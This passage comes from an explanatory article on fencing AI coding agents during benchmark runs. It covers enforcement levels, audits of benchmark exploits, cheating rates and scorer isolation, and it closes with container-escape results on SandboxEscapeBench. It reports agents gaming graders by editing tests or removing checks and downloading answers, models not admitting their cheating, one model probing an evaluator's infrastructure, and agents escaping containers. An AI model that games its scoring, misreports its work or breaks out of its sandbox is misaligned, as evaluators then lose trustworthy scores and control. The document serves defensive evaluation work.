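The developer should also tell the agent which directory it may change, whether it may search the web and what to do if it gets stuck. These instructions are part of the fence because a cooperative agent tries to follow them. *SWE-Chain* tells agents not to look up or copy the released source code, and reinforces this by disabling web search and package installation. *GPUPhysBench* prohibits online resources and uses a language model, Claude Opus 5, to check the logs and code of every run for violations. A run that breaks the rules counts as a failure even if its answer is correct.

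In computer security, cooperative enforcement means a limit that works only if the restricted program complies. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, from the blog georgebuilds, places it at level 1 on a scale from 0 to 4 for how hard a restriction is to bypass. At this level, according to the project's page, "the process can just ignore it". *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, a guide to scoring products on the scale, gives fuller definitions and examples.

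| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, none | Nothing enforces a limit | Unrestricted network access |
| 1, cooperative | The restricted process can ignore or reverse the limit | Advisory rules; a list of forbidden commands |
| 2, software-enforced | Separate software enforces the limit, and only the operator can change it | A filter that passes on approved environment variables |
| 3, kernel-enforced | The operating system's kernel enforces the limit, and nobody can weaken it during the session | Only the project directory is visible |
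| 4, structural | The resource does not exist inside the sandbox | No network interface |

The taxonomy applies this scale separately to seven layers, including the network, file system and credentials. It dates from March 2026, according to TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software vendor Coder. He likes the strength scale but notes that nearly all the project's product scores come from documentation, not hands-on tests. Version 1.0 is pending community review, according to the project. The scale seems more useful as a vocabulary than as a ranking of products.

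Proxy settings are a typical level-1 measure. A proxy is an intermediary for network traffic, and a pair of environment variables direct programs to send their web requests through it. Firma's *The sandbox boundary*, the documentation of a sandboxing project, calls such a variable "a hint, not a constraint" and points out that some programs silently ignore these variables. A cooperative agent could use one of those programs and bypass the proxy without knowing it, so a level-1 measure is adequate only if both the agent and the software it uses respect the limit. Firma slightly understates this problem by holding that the difference between a hint and a constraint doesn't matter for a cooperative agent on a developer's laptop.

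Level 1 can still be enough to protect a score. Yang and colleagues could not switch off one editing tool in OpenAI's Codex, so they told the agent in its prompt not to use it, which they called "soft enforcement". Recorded uses of the tool stayed below 1%. They warned that this figure covers only registered calls to that tool and doesn't establish that the agent obeyed the restriction in spirit. Suppose the developer's agent oversteps a written limit in 1% of runs and all of those runs pass. If its true pass rate is 40%, the formula for contamination gives a bias of 0.01 × (1 − 0.40), or 0.6 percentage points, which is tolerable for most purposes.

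The calculation is valid only if breaches are occasional accidents, so it fails for an adversary. The same limit is useless against an agent that wants a passing score, because the agent can ignore the limit whenever it would otherwise fail and raise its score from 40% to 100%. It is also useless against a hostile agent, which needs only one breach to do damage.

Real side effects are a partial exception even for cooperative agents, because a low breach rate does not undo the harm from each breach. A 1% breach rate over 500 runs means five breaches, and if each one emails a different customer, five customers receive an email. For irreversible actions, the developer should use a level-4 measure and leave the real service out of the sandbox.

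A high score on one layer can be misleading, though. A container without a network interface scores 4 for its network, but the container itself scores only 2 or 3 for isolation from the host, depending on its settings. Under the taxonomy's rule, a layer that depends on the container's boundary can't be stronger than that boundary. The developer can rely on the 4 because her agent isn't trying to leave the container, but she would have to use the lower score if the agent were hostile.

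### Comparing the system before and after

The last measure checks whether the others worked. Before a run, the developer lists the files outside the project with a checksum of each, then makes the same list afterwards and compares the two. Some files, such as logs and caches, change whatever the agent does, so it helps to start a container once without an agent to identify them. If a command prints more than ten megabytes, Inspect's built-in sandboxes keep only the end of the output and report no error, so a long file list could lose its beginning unnoticed. AISI recommends writing large outputs to a file and reading that instead.

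With databases and business software, the comparison can be more exact. *ComplexMCP* (2026) stores the initial state, the target state and the state the agent leaves. It separately counts the elements that the agent had to change and the changes to elements that should have stayed the same. If a task requires one new refund and the agent also alters two customer addresses, the first count is one and the second is two. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), the paper on the ThinkingBox environment, describes a similar comparison for 507 business tasks. The agent can choose its own sequence of steps, but the comparison rejects duplicate records and changes to unrelated objects.

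Such checks find only what someone thought to compare. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) criticises safety benchmarks because their checks are written before any agent has caused harm, so an agent that takes a different route can do damage that the checks miss. The paper proposes a second agent that explores the environment, suggests what harm might look like there and looks for it. Running this judge continuously is expensive and its results vary, so on a laptop it would suit a sample of runs better than all 500.

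A comparison also misses actions that leave no lasting change. An agent may read a reference solution without altering any file, and a file it creates and deletes during the run appears in neither list. The developer therefore also needs the command log, and should at least search it for network requests and the names of the hidden tests.

| Path | Measure | How the developer would notice a breach | What remains open |
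|---|---|---|---|
| Leftovers from earlier runs | A new container for every run | The file list at the start differs from the reference list | Shared memory, processors and outside services |
| Personal settings and credentials | An empty home directory and a short list of variables | A check before the run finds unexpected files or variables | The shared account with the model provider |
| History and reference solutions | A single commit; hidden tests added after the agent stops | A search of the container finds later commits or test names | Fixes that the model remembers from training |
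| Changing software versions | An image identified by its digest | The digest in the log differs from the published one | Clues inside the chosen image |
| Answers on the web | No network in the container | A test connection succeeds when it should fail | Tools that run outside the container |
| Real emails, purchases and deployments | Stubs with invented credentials | The stub's log shows the request | Differences between the stub and the real service |
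| Misunderstood scope | A written instruction | A review of the command log | Breaches that the log does not show |
| Unplanned changes | Comparison before and after | Unexpected differences | Reading, and changes that the agent reverses |

### Low cost and false confidence

None of this requires special hardware or a security team. Anthropic's developer documentation lists the performance overhead of a light process sandbox as very low, that of a container as low and that of a virtual machine as high. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, measured start-up times of about 6 milliseconds for their own process sandbox and 300 milliseconds for a common form of Docker. If the developer uses one container for each of her 500 runs, Docker's start-up adds only two and a half minutes in total. If she starts a new sandbox for each of 40 commands per run, Docker adds 100 minutes and Sandlock adds two.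 Sandlock can also hold back a program's file changes until the developer decides whether to keep them. Its memory limits are partly cooperative. Wang and Zheng consider them sufficient for "trusted-but-buggy code" but recommend stronger kernel controls against deliberate attacks.

A light fence is also easy for others to reproduce, since the image digest, configuration file and starting commit describe most of it. It keeps the agent in something close to an ordinary working environment, whereas stronger isolation can change the task. In some of METR's stricter sandboxes, nothing keeps the clock synchronised, and in one configuration a port scan finds every port open. An agent could fail there for reasons that have little to do with its ability.

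The objection to such fences is that people can mistake them for security. A colleague who hears that the agent ran in a container without a network may conclude that it could not have escaped, and use the same set-up for an agent that tries to escape. The taxonomy calls a much stronger arrangement, a virtual machine with an open network and readable credentials, "a false sense of security". Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about mistake-prevention features also applies here, because the fence will look flawless as long as nobody deliberately tests it.

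To answer this objection, the developer has to state which paths the fence closes, which it leaves open, and which agent it was built for. *DreamBench-SWE* (Singh, 2026), a benchmark of how coding agents manage their memory between sessions, is a good example of how to describe the paths. It describes containers whose file systems exclude the hidden tests and reference solutions, and adds in the same sentence, "we do not claim network isolation". The agent has to be named too, because if the developer replaces the model next year, the container and its settings will be identical, but her evidence that the agent keeps to written limits will be about the old model.

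## How is the score protected from an agent that games the benchmark?

A gaming agent ignores written limits whenever it would otherwise fail. On the leap-year task, it can cheat without leaving its container by looking for the hidden tests, interfering with whatever decides whether they passed, or writing a date function that works only for the dates it expects the tests to use. The log then shows a pass, although the function may be broken.

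CAISI calls it "grader gaming" when an agent exploits a gap in the automatic scoring to get a high score without solving the intended task. It distinguishes this from solution contamination, where the agent finds the answer. An evaluation designed for gaming agents has to address both, because a gaming agent will search for answers that a cooperative agent finds only by accident.

### Why training for passing scores can produce gaming

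Developers train many coding models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and the behaviour in its successful attempts becomes more likely. Gui (2026) explains in *Coding or Cheating?* that success on a coding task usually means passing a hidden set of tests. The tests only approximate a correct repair, and training reinforces anything that passes them, whether or not it is a real solution.

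Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at difficult tasks. In 980 of them it works honestly and passes 49 times (5%). In the other 20 it searches the environment for the answer and passes 18 times by finding it. Searching accounts for 2% of the attempts but 27% of the rewarded ones, so training will make it more common. This process doesn't reward escape or wider harm, so the agent would have a reason to leave the sandbox only if something outside could improve its score. METR judged that the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were mainly trying to understand how their scorer worked.

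There is some evidence that training has this effect. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites a test in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a related model with additional reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The survey calls this suggestive, which seems right because the test compared only one pair of models under one protocol.

Gui tested whether models look for answers even when there are none to find. He took 20 difficult tasks from the Linux kernel, FFmpeg and LLVM, removed all later history, blocked the network and gave each model three attempts per task. Nearly every model still searched for the fix, typically after an honest attempt had stalled, and more models tended to search on harder tasks. He argues that the models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked their answers. The logs are consistent with that, but he had no comparison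 model trained without leaks. His most serious category also includes listing installed software packages, which is ordinary work for at least one task, repairing a package's dependencies.

### An audit of ten benchmarks

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, May 2026) audits ten widely used agent benchmarks. Its tool, BenchJack, directs a coding agent through three stages. The coding agent first maps how the benchmark runs and scores its tasks, noting every point where a tested agent's output reaches the scorer. It then searches for known classes of flaw, with help from conventional code-analysis programs. Finally, it writes and refines an exploit meant to get the highest possible score without solving any task.

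The exploit must start the benchmark through its official entry point, with a default or minimal agent, and may use only information and actions available to a model during an evaluation. This rules out cheating that only the person running the benchmark could do. Requiring a working exploit also makes the findings easier to trust, because anyone can check a score, whereas a long list of suspected flaws takes an expert to verify.

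The ten benchmarks covered areas such as software repair, machine learning, web browsing and desktop use, and had between 17 and 5,030 tasks. BenchJack produced a working exploit for each and a near-perfect score on nine. The exception was AgentBench, whose tasks were too varied for one exploit to cover them all. BenchJack recorded 219 distinct flaws in eight classes. The remedies below come from the Agent-Eval Checklist, a set of 30 yes-or-no questions that Wang and colleagues also wrote for benchmark designers.

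| Class of flaw | Assumption that fails | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent can't affect the place where its work is scored | Run the scorer outside the agent's container |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can't reach the reference solution | Keep answers and scoring criteria out of the agent's file system |
| Remote code execution in the evaluator | The scorer handles the agent's output only as data | Check the output against a fixed format and never execute it as code |
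| Prompt injection of a model judge | The judge assesses the agent's answer and doesn't follow instructions in it | Mark off the answer clearly and cross-check the judge with fixed rules |
| Weak string matching | Only a correct answer matches | Require exact or near-exact matches for short answers |
| Gaps in the evaluation logic | Every task gets a real check | Run an agent that returns empty answers and investigate any score above zero |
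| Trusting untrusted output | Test reports and result files are genuine | Copy the agent's work out before inspecting it and verify the scoring scripts |
| Excessive permissions | The task needs every permission the agent has | Grant permissions task by task |

Isolation failure and trust in untrusted output were the most common causes of the near-perfect scores, each contributing on four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified, for example, restores its own test files before scoring, but it runs them in an environment that the agent's patch has changed and accepts the results reported there. A flaw like this affects every task, while many of the other 219 flaws affect only one, so the total number of flaws is a poor guide to how exposed a benchmark is.

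Wang and colleagues then had a second coding agent patch each benchmark before BenchJack attacked it again. Almost all the original exploits stopped working after one round. But BenchJack found new ones, and the share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, remained highly exploitable. The researchers blame basic design choices that a code patch cannot undo, such as letting the agent and the scorer share an environment.

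The repair loop continued on AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro, the four benchmarks that had responded well to the first patch. After three rounds, fewer than 10% of tasks were exploitable on each, and none were on WebArena and OSWorld. Because the loop continued only on these four, the result shows that a sound design can be repaired but doesn't show that the loop repairs benchmarks in general. WebArena and OSWorld may also still have exploits that BenchJack did not find. A patch might also make the scorer reject honest work. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes a repair loop that checks whether legitimate solutions remain possible and tests the repaired scorer against stronger agents that took no part in the repairs.

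### How often agents game ordinary runs

BenchJack's agent had instructions to cheat, so its scores show what an agent could do, but not how often an agent with ordinary instructions cheats. To find that out, evaluators have to examine the logs of ordinary runs.

NIST's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains how the transcript-analysis tool from CAISI, a part of that standards agency, detects cheating. Several language models read each log alongside its original score, the intended solution and a list of known forms of cheating with examples. The tool averages their confidence ratings, which range from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported detections with an average of at least 5.

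Hamin and Edelman report that grader gaming produced a pass in at least 0.2% of SWE-bench Verified logs. All five cases came from o4-mini, which removed existing checks from the code or added special handling for the test cases, so its own rate was about 1% over 498 tasks. CAISI found no such case in the other four models. The rate was at least 4.8% on an internal version of CVE-Bench, where the agent is meant to use a specified software vulnerability to cause a certain effect on a server. Five models caused the effect in another way, for example by overloading the server. CAISI later noticed that its prompt had never told the agent to use the specified vulnerability, so some of these agents may have broken no stated rule. Their passes were still invalid, because the benchmark was meant to measure whether agents could exploit that vulnerability.

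Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. All five models edited test files on SWE-bench Verified at least once, and o4-mini did so most often, with eight instances. The edits did not affect scores because the benchmark restores those files before scoring. On Cybench, all 14 models tried at least once to guess the secret string, and none succeeded.

These logs date from 2025 or earlier. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, found attempts to exploit the scoring in 38 of 2,912 runs (1.3%) by fourteen newer models. The highest rate for any model was 5.3%. Language models read every run, and people checked each finding. No attempt to tamper with the scorer raised a score. Eight attempts of other kinds earned some credit, but removing it lowered no model's average by more than 0.13 points.

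Cheating rates were higher on security tasks. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examined five models on tasks that required hacking within a defined scope. All five sometimes went outside the scope or broke a rule without being prompted to. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of cases. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the language model that searched the logs may have missed some attempts.

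The rate of reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the intended work, is highest where researchers plant shortcuts on purpose. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted them in artificial machine-learning tasks and judged 57.1% of runs by seven agents to be reward hacking.

| Setting | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, CAISI | Passes through grader gaming | At least 0.2% |
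| CVE-Bench (internal version), CAISI | Passes through grader gaming | At least 4.8% |
| Long engineering tasks, *OWE-Bench* | Attempts, successful or not | 1.3% |
| Hacking tasks, GPT-5.4, AISI | Attempts, successful or not | 14.1% |
| Tasks with planted shortcuts, *BAITBENCH* | Runs judged to be reward hacking | 57.1% |

*EvalSafetyGap* warns against pooling different kinds of reward hacking into one rate, and these figures support that warning. Much of the variation probably comes from the tasks. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) found no reward hacking by any agent on competition mathematics problems, but its automatic check flagged most runs on the BFCL benchmark. When a task could be gamed, the models did so in different ways. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 mostly wrote training data from the test questions, while the GPT models cheated less often, usually by repeating a procedure with different random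 numbers and keeping the best result.

It isn't clear whether more capable models cheat more. CAISI cites a study by Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic in which more capable models generally cheated more on versions of benchmarks that were impossible to pass honestly. An agent can pass these only by finding a loophole, which may favour more capable models. AISI found no clear trend across its five models and concluded that the details of training matter as well as capability.

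### Keeping the verdict out of the agent's reach

The most effective defence is to decide the score somewhere the agent can't influence. This takes more than moving the scorer to another machine, because the evaluator still has to run code the agent wrote to test the repaired date function.

In the leap-year task, the harness can stop the agent, copy the project into a fresh container and run the tests there, so programs and altered tools that the agent left in the old container have no effect. Using clean copies of the tests, which the agent never had permission to change, also prevents it from passing by editing them. But the agent's function runs alongside those tests, and it can still get a false pass if it can read the expected answers or alter the test report. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on Terminal-Bench tasks that used a separate,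 repeatedly hardened container for scoring. The strongest attacker that could read the scoring code still succeeded in 63% of its attempts.

Their own framework, SplitBench, separates running the tests from judging the results. A trusted program, the oracle, holds the expected answers outside both containers. For the leap-year task, it might send the second container a request for the number of days in February 2028. A small adapter there passes the request to the agent's function and returns the output, which the oracle compares with 29. Even if the agent's code controls the entire container, it can't forge a pass, because the expected answer never enters it. Each test, or group of related tests, gets a fresh container. The scoring code can be public as long as the answers and a random number chosen for each run stay secret.

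Many existing frameworks don't fully separate scoring from the agent's environment. Inspect's scorers usually run the tests in the sandbox where the agent worked. METR's Task Standard runs its scoring code in the agent's container and relies on separate user accounts for protection.

The oracle still has to read what the container sends back, and must treat it as untrusted data. Houlamy and colleagues found that the oracle in one of their own conversions reserved memory based on a number reported by the agent's program, so a huge number could have exhausted the host's memory. A safe scorer accepts only values of the expected type and size, and counts a crash, a missing answer or a malformed one as a failure. BenchJack found that MLE-bench did not count a crash in its scoring code as a failure.

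Houlamy and colleagues converted 180 of the 202 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, at a median cost of about $10 each. SplitBench's scores matched those of the original scorers on 98.7% of agent attempts. It also rejected all 429 attacks that coding agents devised during the conversion, 230 of which the original scorers accepted. This is weaker evidence than it seems because the conversion required rejecting those attacks. The harder test used adversarial agents that could read the scoring code but not the answers. SplitBench rejected 75% of their completed attempts, and most of the others exploited weak tests in the original tasks. For example, if a task tests a leap-year function on only three years, a function that handles only those three will pass regardless of the scoring architecture.

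Better tests and clearer rules have to deal with what remains. NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends extra tests that check values the agent has not seen, which would expose a function written for particular dates. CAISI now runs coding evaluations offline, and in security evaluations it allows only package installation and access to selected sites. It also rewrote its CVE-Bench prompt to say that attempts fail unless they use the specified vulnerability. Stating a rule helps only if someone enforces it. Otherwise, agents that follow the rule score lower than agents that ignore it, so the benchmark partly measures obedience.

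### BenchShield and the paths that agents actually use

An audit can show that a benchmark has a loophole, but someone reading a score also wants to know whether the agent used it. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, September 2026) presents a system that monitors an evaluation's infrastructure to find out. Two of its co-authors also developed BenchJack.

BenchShield treats the agent and any untrusted code it invokes as the adversary. The agent may run any command, edit files, adapt to feedback and exploit mistakes in the benchmark. The trusted base contains the host machine, the operating system, the container software and BenchShield's own checking and recording components. BenchShield trusts the scorer only on validated input. An agent that took over the host through a kernel flaw would defeat these defenses, so BenchShield protects a score against gaming but does not contain a hostile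 agent.

Its model of an evaluation has seven conditions:

1. the agent doesn't see protected material;
2. it doesn't control anything that belongs to the scorer;
3. its work reaches the scorer only through declared files;
4. the score comes from the trusted scorer;
5. crashes and malformed results count as failures;
6. nothing protected leaks out or carries over between runs;
7. an accepted result means what the benchmark intends.

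BenchShield can check conditions 1 to 6 from the configuration and recorded events. Condition 7 requires judgement, so language models review the relevant evidence and attach their conclusions, but they cannot change the recorded events.

Before a run, BenchShield looks for exposed paths, which are routes through which protected information could reach the agent or the agent could influence the scorer. During the run, it records what crosses each boundary. It gives one of four verdicts: "Checked" if the run met the conditions, "VectorExposed" if a path existed but nothing indicates that the agent used it, "AgentViolation" if the agent used or tried to use one, and "Inconclusive" if the evidence is insufficient.

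In one Terminal-Bench 3 task, agents had to work out which records belonged to the same customer, and the answers were available in a public repository. One agent developed a method from the records it was given. Another downloaded the answers and submitted groups derived from them. Both got full marks on the exposed task, but only the second committed a violation.

To study such cases, Zheng and colleagues had annotators label 456 runs selected from more than 31,000 public ones. The annotators found reward hacking in 314 (69%). That figure can't be a base rate, because the researchers selected the runs for study and included some in which the agent had been prompted to cheat, but they say it confirms the scale of the problem. The timing is more informative, because the hacking followed a period of legitimate work. The median first attempt came 60% of the way through a run and the median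 first success at 76%, so inspecting only the initial state or the final answer would miss much of what happened.

They then tested the verdicts on 144 runs.

| Type of run | Correct verdict | Wrong verdict | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own reference solution | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest agent, path exposed | 37 | 3 | 10 |
| Exploit | 50 | 2 | 8 |

The reported accuracy of 96% covers only the 126 runs that received a definite verdict. If the inconclusive runs count as misses, it is 84%. The most serious error would be to give an exploit the verdict "Checked", and this never happened. A language model that saw only the task, the agent's transcript and the result achieved 36%, so the infrastructure records seem to add a great deal. However, the exploits were replays of known cases, and the perfect row of results came from reference solutions, which are easier to clear than the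 work of an unpredictable agent.

Zheng and colleagues also compared BenchShield's advance check with BenchJack's. Depending on the benchmark, BenchShield found the complete chain of flaws behind an exploit in 77% to 100% of cases, while BenchJack found it in 23% to 94%. The comparison put BenchJack at a disadvantage because the researchers switched off its exploit-building stage and translated its findings into BenchShield's categories.

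Their most useful result for benchmark designers may be the analysis of which isolation measures would have prevented the exploits they collected. Running the scorer in a separate environment would have removed between 82% and 95% of the exposures under each of conditions 1 to 4. Running the agent without administrator rights would have removed roughly half of those under conditions 1 and 2, and making task files read-only would have removed about a third of those under condition 2. Blocking the network would have removed only 2%, because most of these exploits were local. The 2% figure wouldn't apply to the coding tasks on which Cursor found a model copying fixes from the web.

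None of the measures helped with conditions 5 and 7. In a mathematical proof task, for example, the scorer was properly isolated, but the agent's submission switched off part of the proof checker that the scorer relied on. A "Checked" verdict therefore shows only that the run stayed within the declared boundaries, not that the agent did what the benchmark's designers intended. The formal verification behind BenchShield covers its model of an evaluation, not the sandbox software, and BenchShield can check tasks only after they have been converted to the BenchFlow framework.

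### Can a security benchmark rely on the model's restraint?

Abdelnabi and colleagues distinguish inner protections, which come from an agent's alignment, from outer protections, which are built into its environment. A rule in the prompt relies only on inner protections, while a separate scorer is an outer protection. The researchers argue that current benchmarks depend almost entirely on inner protections, and that this is a mistake when the benchmark measures skill at attacking systems. For instance, an agent looking for a subtle flaw in a well-tested cryptographic library may find it easier to break out of an ordinary container and read the answer. They conclude that the environment has to be more secure than the target.

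The argument is rather quick to infer what an agent will do from what it can do. An agent may be able to attack the benchmark and still not try. AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating, and most runs in *OWE-Bench* contained no attempt. Inner protections evidently have some effect, and better training might strengthen them.

Even rare cheating can make a score unreliable when honest success is rare. If an agent can honestly solve 2% of the tasks in a hard security benchmark and passes by cheating in 4.8% of runs, the rate CAISI found on CVE-Bench, its measured score is 0.952 × 0.02 + 0.048, or about 6.7%. More than 70% of its passes are then false. Gui's results suggest that agents are also more likely to look for shortcuts on hard tasks.

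Asking agents to use valid methods doesn't help much either. In *BAITBENCH*, prompts that stressed this reduced reward hacking by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted solutions they had recognised as invalid. These were machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts, so the number may not carry over to security benchmarks. Evaluators also can't easily confirm afterwards that an agent complied. When AISI asked models about their cheating, the models did not reliably admit to it and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it.

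AISI also reports a case where only the outer protections worked. A configuration error had made a security task impossible, and the model kept looking for another way to succeed. It eventually ran code on an external internet service in an attempt to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt set off an alarm and did no damage, but AISI believes it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

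Outer protections aren't enough on their own, however. They don't prevent an agent from satisfying a weak test, and a task that needs the open web may leave its answers where the agent can find them. In those cases the evaluator depends on the agent's restraint or on reviewing the logs. The argument therefore supports only a narrower conclusion, that a security benchmark needs outer protections in addition to inner ones.

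Abdelnabi and colleagues accept that sandboxes can fail and propose two ways of testing them. One is to plant canaries, which are random values placed where an honest agent has no reason to look. If a canary appears in the agent's output, the score is void, but this test misses an agent that reads the protected files without repeating the canary. The other is to instruct an agent to cheat and give it a computing budget. If it can't compromise the benchmark after spending, say, $10,000, the evaluator treats the benchmark as secure enough for tasks that cost less than $10,000 to solve. The result depends on the attacking model, so the evaluator would have to repeat the test whenever a stronger model appears.

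## What does it take to contain a hostile agent?

BenchShield's verdicts are only as reliable as the machine that produces them. A hostile agent may attack that machine, because controlling it would let the agent rewrite a verdict, read the answer keys and move on to other systems. To contain such an agent, an evaluator has to assume the agent controls everything inside the sandbox, including the files, the running programs and the administrator account, so protection has to come from outside the sandbox.

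Assuming that an agent is hostile can be appropriate even when the model is well-behaved. Anthropic warns that agents may take unintended actions because of model error or prompt injection, which means instructions placed in content the agent processes. In its example, a malicious file contains instructions to send customer data to an outside server. A network rule can block the transfer whether or not the model is hostile.

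The evaluator has to protect the host machine, the network, the credentials, the other runs and the harness, because a hostile agent needs to compromise only one of them.

### The host machine

Programs use system calls to have the kernel do what they cannot do alone, such as open a file or send data. A flaw in the kernel code that handles a call may let an agent escape the sandbox. In an ordinary container, the agent's system calls go straight to the host's kernel. Linux has roughly 40 million lines of code, according to shayon.dev's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation*. All the containers on a machine share the kernel's internal data, so one flaw in how the kernel processes network packets affects every container.

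Stronger designs move most of this machinery into the sandbox and leave only a narrow interface to the host. gVisor uses a user-space kernel, an ordinary program that imitates Linux and handles the agent's system calls. METR explains that an attack written for the host's kernel reaches the imitation instead. A filter on the host also restricts the system calls that gVisor's own process can make.

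A virtual machine gives the agent a real kernel of its own. A hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, separates this kernel from the host with help from the processor. A microVM, such as one run by Amazon's Firecracker, simulates only a few essential devices, which leaves the agent less code to attack. A full virtual machine simulates more hardware and can run almost any operating system. In either kind, an agent that takes over its own kernel remains inside the virtual machine.

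| Isolation | What handles the agent's system calls | Trusted base | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's kernel | The whole host kernel, the container software and its settings | Low, but one kernel flaw exposes every sandbox on the machine |
| User-space kernel (gVisor) | A program that imitates Linux | gVisor and the part of the host kernel it still uses | Some programs behave differently than on Linux |
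| MicroVM (such as Firecracker) | The sandbox's own kernel | The hypervisor, the processor and the host software that supports them | Fixed memory and processors; some programs fail |
| Full virtual machine | The sandbox's own kernel | The same, plus more simulated devices | More memory and a slower start |

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) cites advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that a standard container is generally not a strong security boundary on its own. The centre recommends at least a hypervisor, with a container inside it to remove unnecessary privileges. According to the paper, large model providers typically use microVMs or gVisor, while much open-source agent software still uses ordinary Docker containers.

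This ranking is based on how much code each option exposes to the agent. That is reasonable, since an agent can't exploit a flaw in code it can't reach, but it doesn't measure how often each option fails. Evidence for choosing between isolation and other kinds of defence is also scarce. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviewed 39 papers and found that researchers test isolation designs and permission systems against attackers, but almost never compare the two on a shared benchmark.

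The drawbacks are easier to document. On METR's platform, the microVMs that use Amazon's Nitro hypervisor can't run 32-bit programs, and a debugger can attach only to a program it started. A web browser fails unless the evaluator switches off the browser's own sandbox. Memory and processor capacity are fixed in advance, so a task can't use more for a demanding step. Any of these limits could lower an agent's score on a debugging or browsing task.

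METR also offers microVMs through Kata Containers, software that runs containers inside small virtual machines. In the stricter configurations, every program has to wait until the system has recorded its start. On half a processor, a loop that ran one program after another started about 35 a second, compared with about 410 without the wait. At those rates, a build that starts 10,000 programs in sequence would take almost five minutes instead of 24 seconds. Parallel work slowed much less, and METR found no slowdown with 64 such loops running at once. Here the monitoring causes the delay, not the virtual machine, so a slow "secure sandbox" may become much faster if the evaluator accepts a less complete record.

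gVisor (2026) reports that the project's compatibility has grown significantly and demonstrates it with a system of three agents, each of whose capabilities runs in a sandbox. The demonstration shows that a complex agent can run on gVisor, although it comes from the project itself and measures neither speed nor resistance to attack. Graphics processors remain awkward on METR's platform, where none of the hardened options supports them. A task that needs one has to use an ordinary container, with the host's kernel exposed. If the task also runs untrusted code, METR advises compensating with no internet access, closer monitoring and human approval, or using a dedicated machine.

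### What AISI tells evaluators not to rely on

Several common precautions do not contain an adversarial model. For example, AISI tells evaluators not to rely on running the model as a non-root user, an account without administrator rights. METR's strict setting limits the damage by removing most of the usual powers of root, the administrator account.

Passing Inspect's start-up checks doesn't show that the sandbox is secure either. Inspect requires a minimum version of Docker only because it needs certain features, and it doesn't check whether security updates are installed. AISI leaves patching to the evaluator, who has to update Docker, the underlying container software and the host's operating system, even if the host is remote.

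Inspect's block on writing to the host's files covers only shared folders. An agent may still gain access to the host if its container has extended privileges or can reach the host's devices or Docker's controls. The evaluator has to review the whole configuration because one permissive setting can undo the protection the others provide.

Lists of forbidden commands are weaker still. Rashidi describes an experiment in which a language model proposed ways around 1,709 real lists and the researchers tested these bypasses in a sandbox. Depending on the type of bypass, between 69% and 98.6% of the lists were vulnerable. A shell offers many ways to produce the same effect, and the author of a list has to anticipate all of them.

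### SandboxEscapeBench

AISI released SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark of container escapes, in March 2026. Each of the 18 scenarios contains a deliberately introduced weakness from a known class. Four concern orchestration software, which manages containers across many machines. Eight concern the configuration of a container or the software that runs it, and six concern the kernel.

A test of whether agents can escape a container needs a safe place for those that do. Marchand and colleagues put each container inside a virtual machine with no known vulnerabilities and stored a secret string in the virtual machine's file system. An agent passes by submitting the string, which it should be able to read only by leaving the container. The virtual machine still separates an escaped agent from the computer running the harness. Because the agents also had internet access, this setup wouldn't by itself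 prevent harm to outside systems.

During development, models found four unintended ways to reach the string. At least two relied on login credentials that the researchers had left at their defaults in the virtual machine. The team specialises in such tests, yet it made this error in the layer that was supposed to make the test safe. It fixed the faults and then read the logs of successful runs to check that the agents had used the intended weakness.

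Agents knew they were in a container and had to escape, but they didn't know which weakness it had. They had a shell and, in most scenarios, administrator rights inside the container. Nobody monitored them, and they had no reason to be discreet. Each model made five attempts at each scenario. The models in the original test had a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, while those added later had 100 million.

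| Model | Token limit per attempt | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.5 million | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 18% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 49% |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | about 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | about 66% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | about 67% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | about 84% |

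The last four percentages are calculated from the paper's failure counts, assuming each model made the planned 90 attempts. For Opus 4.5, the paper gives 49% in one place and 56% in another.

An expert rated the scenarios from 1 to 5 by how long a security professional would need to solve them, and two other experts independently gave similar ratings. A professional would solve levels 1 and 2 in under 30 minutes, and AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* puts the hardest scenarios at one to two hours for an experienced professional. In the original test, the larger models did well at levels 1 and 2, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts at level 3, and no model solved anything at levels 4 or 5. Within about two months, Mythos Preview had solved each of the 18 scenarios at least once in five attempts.

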